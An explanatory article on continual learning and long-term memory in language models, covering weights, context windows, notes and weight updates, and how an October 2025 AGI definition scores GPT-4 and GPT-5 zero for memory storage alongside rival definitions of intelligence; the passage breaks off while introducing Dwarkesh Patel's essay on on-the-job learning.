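# Continual learning and long-term memory in definitions of AGI, and the evidence on progress

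## How language models hold information, and what continual learning would add

Continual learning is the ability to gain knowledge or skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones. People do this all their lives. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, does most of its learning before release. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text and normally leaves it unchanged after release until a newer version replaces it. This difference matters to the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Under an October 2025 definition of AGI, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to stably acquire and keep new information from recent experience.

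Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant for a sales report on Monday. The assistant opens with several paragraphs of prose, so she tells it to start with a table and give sums in thousands of euros. The second draft is right. On Friday she asks for another report. Whether its first draft is right depends on where Monday's correction was stored. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI systems, lists three places where a language model can hold information: the weights, the context window and external memory.

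### Training, release and frozen weights

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random. During training the model predicts the next piece of a text, a procedure measures the error, and every weight moves a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With θ for all the weights together, L for the error and η for a small step size, one step is

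θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

and training repeats it over the whole body of text. Whatever the model can answer without looking anything up, from French grammar to the capital of Peru, is in θ afterwards. The facts have no separate addresses there. Each is spread over many weights, and each weight serves many facts, which is one reason why, as *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes, memory held inside a model is harder to inspect and edit than memory held outside it.

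Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance with human ratings of the model's answers, and release the result. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, stresses that this adjustment happens in large blocks before release. Telling the model during a chat that it did well doesn't change its weights. The explainer also argues that keeping the weights fixed is useful, because if every piece of feedback altered the model, hostile users could easily teach it racism, and even well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training.

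Information in a model's weights lasts as long as the developer keeps that version of the model in service, and using it takes up no space in the context window. Adding new information to the weights requires more training. The information also becomes outdated, because the weights contain nothing about events after the training text ends.

### The context window

The context window is the text, images and sound that a model can take into account at once. It holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. The model can use new information as soon as it enters the window, and a single sentence can change what the model does. When material in the window improves the model's performance without changing its weights, this is called in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the effect widely known in 2020, when it could take on a new task from a few worked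 examples in the prompt. In-context learning is also why the analyst's second draft on Monday was right.

A session is one continuous interaction, and the software clears the context when the session ends. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google researchers, explains that nothing in the context reaches the parameters that hold long-term knowledge, so a new skill or fact is lost once it leaves the window. An assistant with no other memory starts Friday's session with the same weights it had on Monday, and opens with several paragraphs of prose. The analyst could correct it every week for a year and the next first draft would be no better.

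She could instead keep Monday's session open, or paste the old conversation into the new one. This works well for a single correction four days old, but causes problems as text accumulates. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token draws on the others through a mechanism called attention. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so twice the text takes about four times the work. They class the context window as precise but short-lived memory, limited by its size and lost when the session ends.

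Context windows have grown a great deal. Early GPT models had room for about 4,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, since superseded, could hold about 2 million, or about 25 novels according to Transformer. But models tend to make more use of the beginning and end of a long context than of its middle, according to *AI Meets Brain*, so a correction in the middle of months of conversation may have no effect even though it is still in the window.

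### External memory

External memory means notes, files or a database outside the weights, from which software puts text back into the context. On Monday the harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its context) has the model write a line to a file: "Sales reports: table first, sums in thousands of euros." On Friday the harness searches the file and places that line in the context ahead of the analyst's request, and the model gets the first draft right. The weights have not changed since Monday. The model has again learned in context, this time from text supplied by a search.

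A note lasts until someone deletes it, and storage is cheap. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists several advantages of notes over a long context, including selective retrieval from months of history, deletion, and control over who can see what. It also cites experiments in which a modest context with well-chosen retrieved text beat a very long context on many tasks. A company can also keep its notes when it changes models. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that memory accumulated with one model carried over to others, although the researchers were testing their own memory system, Spark.

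Information gets lost in different ways here. The model may never write the note, or may write it too vaguely to help ("user prefers concise reports"). The search may miss it on Friday because the analyst asks for "the weekly numbers" and the note is about "sales reports". Over years, the store either grows without limit or needs compression. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for combining several forms of memory, point out that heavy compression can discard important information. They also argue that notes have a deeper limit: a frozen model can use them only with the abilities it already has, so notes alone will not adapt it to a fundamental change in its work.

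### Updating the weights

The remaining option is a weight update, which changes the model's weights through further training. Someone turns Monday's correction into training examples, such as requests for sales reports paired with reports in the right format. Training on these examples adjusts the weights until the model uses the format without being reminded, so on Friday the assistant doesn't need the old conversation or a note.

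A released model serves millions of people, so training it to give one customer sums in thousands of euros could change its answers for everyone else. A common solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones, so that each customer can have a separate add-on. An add-on is about the size of a short phone video, according to Transformer, which judges the method good for small adjustments but inadequate for large new skills. LoRA does not remove the other difficulties listed in *Learning on the Job*: the need for training infrastructure, new evaluation and safety checks for every update, and the risk of damaging the model's existing abilities.

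*Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving the effects of context into the weights, offers two measures of whether an update has worked. The consolidation rate is the share of the improvement from context that remains after the context is removed. Suppose the assistant gets the format right 10% of the time by default, 90% of the time with Monday's correction in the window, and 70% of the time after an update, without the correction in the window. The rate is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%. The retention rate is the share of its original performance that the model keeps on everything the update was not meant to change.

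Both can be hard to keep high over many updates. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. A typical one was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% if training had used 24 varied examples per fact. Without this training, the model scored about 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient. The prompt was therefore a far more dependable place for new information than the weights. The figures apply only loosely to the analyst's case, because a formatting habit differs from an invented fact and the model was small.

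### Catastrophic forgetting, stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. A single round of training on adding two spoiled its answers for adding one.

A network with just two weights shows why this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Training it to output 2 for the input (1, 1) brings both weights to 1. Suppose it is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). This raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because only w₁ affects the output for that input. The new output is correct, but the old input now produces 4. Both outputs would be correct with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training that alternates between the two examples will reach those values.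 Training on the new example alone doesn't, because the error it reduces doesn't include the error on the old example.

Freezing both weights would have protected the old answer but prevented the network from learning the new one. This is the trade-off between stability, which is keeping what a network has learned, and plasticity, which is its ability to learn new things. A released language model is at the stable extreme. Developers can train it further and limit what it loses by mixing old training material with new, as the alternating examples do above, but they must then store the old material and pay to train on it again. Experiments on training a model further without erasing what it has learned are largely attempts to improve on this trade-off.

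### The hippocampus and the neocortex

People forget things over time, but learning a new colleague's name does not erase the names of the others. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed an influential explanation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They started from patients such as HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and surrounding tissue on both sides. HM's intellect was intact and he seemed to remember the distant past, but he could form almost no new memories of events. In some severe cases, patients with such damage also lost memories from as far back as fifteen years or more before it, which suggests that memories depend on the hippocampus at first and only gradually become independent of it.

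In their account, the brain has two learning systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common, while the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) explains why the neocortex has to learn slowly. Any one experience is a single sample of the world, so small changes give a better average, and the right change to one connection depends on the state of all the others. But an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to learn from that one encounter. Storing it in the neocortex with one large change could disrupt what the animal knows about other, less dangerous creatures, which is catastrophic forgetting again. So the hippocampus records the encounter in its own distinct pattern of activity and later replays it to the neocortex a little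 at a time, mixed with other memories. Recordings from resting and sleeping rodents show such replay, sped up about twentyfold, and interfering with the brain activity that accompanies it impairs the lasting storage of memories in rats.

AI researchers have adopted the scheme quite literally. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens a model's initial training to slow learning in the cortex, in-context learning to the hippocampus, and later training on past contexts to replay during sleep. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes a sleep phase, in which a model stops taking in new data and moves recent memories into more stable parameters. Dorovatas and colleagues advocate a similar division, with a store of experience for quick use and occasional updates to the model from it.

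The parallel is inexact in one important way. The hippocampus keeps memories until replay has consolidated them in the neocortex, whereas a context window does not persist between sessions, and an ordinary notes file has no process that trains the model on its contents. The division between hippocampus and neocortex also now looks less clear. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledged that the hippocampus does some generalising and that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already holds. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* goes further, describing the simple split as under challenge because people can learn the structure of new material in minutes.

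### Three meanings of continual learning

Researchers and companies use the term for at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

The most modest form of continual learning is remembering facts about a user, such as the analyst's preference for a table with figures in thousands of euros. A notes file can handle facts like these.

Getting better at a task with practice requires more. After fifty reports, a human assistant works faster, knows which regional office sends in faulty figures, and has learned preferences the analyst never stated. In people, this ability is partly separate from memory for facts and events. McClelland and colleagues describe patients with hippocampal damage who still improved, over several practice sessions, at tracing a figure seen in a mirror. An AI system might keep the benefit of practice in notes about what worked, in changed weights,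 or in both. Finding out whether it has benefited requires measuring its performance over a long series of tasks.

Absorbing new knowledge into the weights is the oldest meaning in machine learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it for neural networks as a repeated update, which one can write as

θₙ₊₁ = Uₙ(θₙ, eₙ, sₙ)

where θₙ is the current set of weights, eₙ is the new experience and sₙ is anything kept to help with learning, such as old examples. For agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools, the same paper has a separate and wider definition, under which the change may be in the harness, the weights or both.

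The dispute over whether the wider definition is a fair extension or lowers the bar is partly about words. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) avoids it by asking when a method changes a capability, where the change is stored and how the update happens. But the methods also differ in practice. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that alter prompts, weights and compressed contexts on the same sequences of problems, and found that different changes in the world called for different kinds of update. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the answers of a better-informed one, accumulated knowledge stably but struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which trains on a score for each attempt, handled changed facts best but was easily disrupted by unreliable scores. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggests that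 updating weights and keeping experience in context can also work together, since further training can improve how an agent uses that experience.

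## The AGI definition that gives current models zero for long-term memory storage

The zero for memory comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, which appeared in October 2025. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, is the first of its 33 authors and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal is the last, so calling the definition Bengio-led is imprecise. The others include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the paper, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

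"A Definition of AGI" aims to define AGI precisely enough to measure progress. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered treating AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The system doesn't need a body. A score of 100% would take more than a university degree, because it stands for mastery of every ability on the test.

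### Ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence

The test based on that definition uses a list of mental abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at recalling lists of words are usually good at recalling lists of numbers too, both tests probably draw on a common ability.

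*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) summarises CHC theory as a three-level hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) and processing speed. A single factor for general intelligence, known as g, is at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests of the past three decades follow this scheme. Hendrycks and his co-authors call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though their reference list includes two 2019 articles that challenge it.

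The definition has ten broad abilities, each contributing up to 10% of the AGI Score. The weights are equal partly to reward breadth and partly because nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, fluid reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests well. *A Definition of AGI* points out that this needn't hold for AI systems, so it gives reasoning no extra weight.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
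|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active use | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
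| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%, the figure that Fourati uses. GPT-4 scored zero for four abilities, and GPT-5 improved on all of them except long-term memory storage.

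Both models do score points for retrieval, because those tests cover facts that training put into their weights, such as the capital of Peru. The tests measure how readily a model can produce such facts and how often it makes them up. The storage tests instead measure whether it can keep information it has come across since its release.

### What the memory test requires

Appendix F of the paper divides the ten points for storage among three kinds of memory. Associative memory, worth four points, links previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Meaningful memory, worth three points, keeps the gist of stories and events. Verbatim memory, also worth three, keeps information exactly as it first appeared. The nine items are as follows.

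| Item | Points | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal association | 2 | Name a person from a face or voice | 48 hours |
| Personalization adherence | 1 | Use the Oxford comma, as the user prefers, without a reminder | A week |
| Procedural association | 1 | Clean up a dataset by a method that the user taught | A week |
| Story recall | 1 | Answer questions about a new 3,000-word story | 48 hours |
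| Movie recall | 1 | Explain a character's motives in a film | 48 hours |
| Episodic context recall | 1 | Summarise earlier conversations with the user | A week |
| Short sequence recall | 1 | Reproduce a phone number, a limerick or a short proof | 48 hours |
| Set recall | 1 | Name the members of a set of 10 to 20 words | 48 hours |
| Design recall | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram | 48 hours |

For all nine, the test must take place in a separate session from the one in which the system first received the information. Otherwise the information could still be in the context window, and the test would measure working memory. Testers must also disable external tools, such as internet search.

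The delays are measured in experience rather than clock time. Between hearing a phone number and having to repeat it, the system must go through "48 hours' worth of experiences". That would be two days of seeing, hearing and talking for a person, but it might be anything from a few short conversations to millions of words for a text-only assistant. The appendix doesn't convert the delay into an amount of text, so two testers could set tests of very different difficulty.

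The analyst who wanted her sales reports to start with a table was in effect running the personalisation test. In a very similar example from the paper, a user asks for a balance sheet that follows a new standard discussed earlier in the week. An assistant with only frozen weights and a cleared context can't comply.

### Long contexts and search as "capability contortions"

Developers can already work around the missing memory by keeping months of material in a long context, or by storing it outside the model and searching it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a system's strong abilities to make up for its weak ones. In their view, contortions create a brittle illusion of general ability and can mislead people about when AGI will arrive.

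A long context uses working memory in place of long-term storage. "A Definition of AGI" argues that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the context. The paper argues that RAG conceals two weaknesses in the model, which cannot reliably recall facts that its weights already hold and has no changing memory of its own experience. A search can supply a missing fact, but the paper does not accept it as a substitute for the integrated memory that learning and long-term understanding require.

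They suggest a possible remedy, a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in experience, such as a LoRA adapter (a small add-on of extra weights). In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) also suggest that lasting weight updates might be a solution. Adam Khoja is one of the AGI definition's 33 authors, and Hendrycks contributed to the article. Khoja and Hiscott sort the remaining obstacles to AGI by the size of the advance each would need. They think ordinary research and engineering would probably deal with vision, hearing, speed and hallucination. Only long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough, which they expect to be on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models, well short of a new paradigm.

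Cost is a stronger argument than principle against using workarounds for long-term memory. People who fill a context window with months of conversation pay for the computation at every request. But whether the approach fails to scale depends on the engineering available at the time. Context windows are far larger than they used to be, and a few well-chosen notes take up little of that space.

The paper also reports no experiment that compares a workaround with a continually adjusted adapter. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, a small model did far better with new facts in its prompt than in its weights, which suggests that weight updates can be less dependable. A workaround that retains more than the proposed remedy is hard to dismiss as an illusion. The paper's argument is stronger for tasks that call for a new skill, because notes don't change a frozen model's underlying abilities.

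### How far to trust the zero

The score of zero for a model on its own hardly needs testing, because the weights are frozen, the new session starts with an empty context, and the testers have switched off the tools. Nothing from two days ago can reach the model, so it could only guess which of several fictional people was the botanist.

This may be why the paper contains no data from individual memory trials, such as how many stories the models read, which questions they faced or how many they got wrong. It gives only the scores and a statement that both models lack appreciable storage abilities. The score is 0% in the table but "near 0%" in the discussion. The zero is therefore best read as a conclusion from how the models work, not as the measured result of a large experiment.

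The scoring is coarse as well. Eight of the nine items carry a single point, and the published scores are all whole points. In the set recall test, precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the original set that it names) should both be at least 90%. A system that names 17 of 20 words with no mistakes has a recall of 85%, so it gets the same score as a system that remembers none.

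Some items also depend on sight or hearing, so a low score might reflect poor vision more than poor memory. A system can't earn the points for film and design recall with text alone, and most of the examples for cross-modal association involve faces, voices or pictures.

#### Whether built-in memory counts

The biggest uncertainty is what testers should count as part of the system. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later sessions. The rule against external tools doesn't mention this kind of memory.

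An assistant that handles only text and keeps good notes could pass six of the one-point items: preferences, procedures, stories, past conversations, short sequences and sets of words. (The last assumes that the tester accepts a list of words without also showing the paper's slideshow of images.) It would score 6% for storage if its notes count as part of the system, and 0% if they count as an external tool. Adding the same memory to GPT-5 would raise its AGI Score from 57% to 63% in the first case and leave it at 57% in the second, although the user would see no difference between the two.

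The contortions argument favours excluding notes from the memory test. "A Definition of AGI" says that RAG still retrieves facts from a database even when adapted to private documents, and it proposes a remedy that changes the model's weights. Human memory tests similarly don't let people look up the answers in a diary.

But the nine items in Appendix F test what a system does, not how it does it. None requires a change to the weights, and the adapter is only one form that a memory system "might" take. The authors find that current models lack a persistent, updatable store for private interactions, and a notes file seems to fit that description. They also leave search on in the test of current affairs, so a model with outdated weights can earn credit for general knowledge by looking up the current president.

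Either reading is reasonable, as long as testers say which one they used. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues about AI evaluation in general that a base model and a product built from it are different objects of study, and that evidence about one doesn't automatically carry over to the other. GPT-5 can therefore score zero while an assistant built on it remembers its user's preferences.

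#### What full marks would leave open

Khoja and Hiscott treat long-term memory storage and continual learning as the same thing, the capacity to keep learning from experience and adapt over the long term. The items in Appendix F are narrower, and most test whether a system can remember what someone told or showed it. Procedural association comes closest to testing a skill, but the user teaches every step and the system only has to repeat the steps later.

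The storage items don't test whether a system improves with practice, such as whether its fiftieth sales report is better than its first. They also don't test whether new learning has damaged older abilities, although a tester could find some of the damage by rerunning the rest of the battery. A system with an excellent notes file might therefore do well on storage without improving through practice or storing anything new in its weights.

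The definition does include a one-point item for learning from feedback, under on-the-spot reasoning. It uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. A system earns the point by making fewer than 15 errors, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned it. But the item only tests how well a system adapts during the task, so the system doesn't have to remember anything in a later session.

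### A score of 90% without lasting memory

A system with full marks for every ability except storage would have an AGI Score of 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. The paper acknowledges this case as a limitation of the total score. Such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, but a reader who saw only the total would not know this. A human parallel is HM, the patient whose intellect was intact although he could form almost no new memories of events. The paper compares intelligence to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

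They also accept that other weights could be reasonable, and CHC theory doesn't determine which weights are right for a machine. If storage counted for 30% and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, the score of the system with amnesia would fall from 90% to 70%, and GPT-5's from 57% to about 44%.

Fourati argues that the problem lies in averaging itself, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He replaces it with a family of averages,

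AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each as a percentage of its maximum. The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Low scores count for more as p falls. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 25, the three results are 62.5, 50 and 40.

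Fourati then averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a very small number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a number a million times smaller would give about 4%. The combined score of 24% is much less sensitive to the choice of replacement.

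Fourati also observes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the puzzles don't test long-term memory, and there is no reason a percentage of puzzles solved should match a percentage of human ability.

His calculation for an imagined successor to GPT-5 is more informative. He raises its storage score from 0% to 30% of the maximum and leaves the other scores unchanged. The ordinary average rises by only three points, as it would for the same improvement in any other ability, but the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. How much a modest memory appears to matter therefore depends largely on the formula, and we need tests on real work to find out how much it matters in practice.

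Totals can hide differences within an ability too. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point because gains and losses cancelled out, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Two systems could both score 4% for storage, one by passing all the associative items and the other by passing the verbatim items and story recall. The first would remember the analyst's preferred format, while the second might still open every report with several paragraphs of prose.

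### Human tests applied to machines

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, questions the use of human tests on machines. Standardised tests have the advantage that different testers can follow the same procedure. This doesn't establish that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure when a machine takes it (construct validity), or that a score means the same for a machine as for a person (measurement invariance).

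The delays in Appendix F help to show how well people's brains have stored what they learned, because people forget some of it within two days. But a phone number saved in a file is the same after two days or two years. A notes-based system could pass the test by saving the number and finding it again, so its result would not measure consolidation.

The relative difficulty of the items may also change. Most people find it easier to remember the gist of a story than twenty unrelated words. A system that can look up saved text can easily reproduce the words, but judging what mattered in the story may be harder.

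People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on others, which is part of the reason psychologists speak of general intelligence. Machines need not share this pattern. GPT-5, for example, has full marks for mathematics and none for storage. The paper proposing the definition partly allows for this by giving the abilities equal weight and recommending the full profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

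These objections weaken the 57% total more than the zero. Adding up the scores makes sense only if they are comparable, and their meaning may differ between people and machines. The zero is simpler to interpret. If an assistant can't repeat today the address its user gave it yesterday, the user has lost something useful, whether or not the test measures the same faculty in a person.

### Scores for newer models

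The authors designed the definition so that other people could apply it. It describes tasks and mostly avoids relying on particular datasets, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. This should help the definition outlast individual benchmarks, but it also gives testers plenty of discretion. For example, six points depend on how they treat notes. The authors expect different people to produce their own estimates and leave readers to decide whether the grading is reasonable.

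In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and other researchers were still using those scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) presents a mathematical model of how using AI might strengthen or weaken human thinking. It uses GPT-5's results as "frontier-model scores" to represent the ability of current AI.

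The model by Jolakoski and colleagues includes only two kinds of intelligence, so they put memory storage in the crystallised group with general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and retrieval. GPT-5 scores 33 out of 50 in that group, or 66%, and this total doesn't show its zero for storage. They say they use the scores to calibrate the model, not as a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

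## Arguments over whether general intelligence requires learning over time

*A Definition of AGI* gives long-term memory storage a tenth of the total score. Other definitions range from equating intelligence with learning to not mentioning learning at all. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the disagreement to the early decades of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI as the science of making machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, emphasised tasks that a machine had neither seen nor been prepared for. A chess program fits Minsky's description, but McCarthy's requires a machine that can learn.

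### Definitions that put learning first

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, sides with McCarthy. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is roughly how much skill a system gains, over a range of tasks, from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that also applies to other tasks. A chess program may have no such ability, and Chollet attributes the intelligence involved to the people who wrote it.

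If two assistants start with the same knowledge and learn to write equally good sales reports, one from five corrections and the other from five million examples, Chollet's measure of intelligence ranks the first far higher. It makes no difference whether the corrections changed the weights, and the definition doesn't require the skill to last. A system with frozen weights could therefore qualify as intelligent if it learned efficiently from its context. Its training would count as prior knowledge, not as evidence of intelligence.

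*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), a paper that treats learning as a physical process, separates having abilities from gaining them. It defines the efficiency of learning as

I_eff = ΔC_u / W_diss

where C_u is the useful structure that a system holds, ΔC_u is the amount it gains over a period of learning, and W_diss is the energy it dissipates in the process. A released model that has stopped learning gains nothing, so its efficiency is zero. The paper points out that this doesn't make its intelligence zero, because the structure from training is still there. The difference is like that between income and savings.

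In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, describes intelligence as the capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and has to accept tasks and information that its designers didn't foresee. Under this definition, a system that only applies what it already knows isn't intelligent, however well it performs. A frozen model that adapts during a session but then loses what it learned is a borderline case, and would probably need some lasting memory to qualify.

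In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) write that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reached this wording by comparing definitions from psychologists, many of which stress learning. Their own definition doesn't mention learning, but they regard it as implied. An agent can't know in advance what it will meet in so many environments, so it has to learn in order to do well.

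Their formal measure adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on the complete history of its observations, rewards and actions. Learning means responding differently as this history grows, even if the rule itself never changes.

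Under this definition, a model with frozen weights can therefore still do well, but clearing its context holds it back. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If each coin instead comes up heads 90% of the time, guessing one earns an average of 18 cents a round, and guessing two earns 81 cents. A model that can see the earlier rounds in its context can switch to guessing two without any change to its weights. If the software clears the context after every round, the model has no reason to switch and keeps earning an average of 18 cents a round. The definition has no pass mark, so a model that forgets between sessions still has some intelligence, but it would have more if it could remember.

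### Definitions that measure performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets no condition about learning, so a system with frozen weights would qualify if it did enough jobs better than people. Whether AGI requires continual learning therefore depends on how much of this work requires it, which is an empirical question.

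*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also judges a system by what it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the framework disregards the processes behind a system's capabilities, so frozen weights don't disqualify it. But the framework counts learning new skills among a general system's capabilities. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the framework's performance thresholds. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Because the standard covers only most tasks, a model that loses new skills when a session ends might still qualify.

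*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from Google DeepMind, covers learning and memory in more detail. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, the ability to acquire knowledge, skills or understanding "through experience, study, or instruction", and memory, the ability to "store and retrieve information over time". Under these definitions, failing to replace an outdated fact is a failure of learning, while losing the new fact a week later is a failure of memory. In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and Morris, say that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and that truly robust and adaptive behaviour calls for systems that also retain what they learn.

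A system with frozen weights could still qualify, because Burnell and colleagues are neutral about how a system remembers. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the separate parts and a test of the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs. An assistant with a built-in notes file could therefore get credit for memory that *A Definition of AGI* might not count. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

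Testers would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A score below the median for any faculty would indicate a significant weakness. So far, the paper profiles only imaginary systems, and its authors consider existing tests inadequate in some areas, including learning. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build tests for these areas. According to the framework, researchers still need to establish how much a weakness in one faculty matters in real work.

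*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the definitions that measure performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially pass, while Chollet's may be so tight that its benchmarks measure only an aptitude for one kind of puzzle. A system with frozen weights could in principle meet any of these definitions except Wang's. Whether it could meet the more demanding ones in practice depends largely on what people's jobs require.

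### What people learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that most jobs require learning over time. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more on tools that used language models to help produce the show. The models tidied transcripts, chose clips and helped write essays. These short tasks, with text as both input and output, should have suited the models well, but he rated their work five out of ten.

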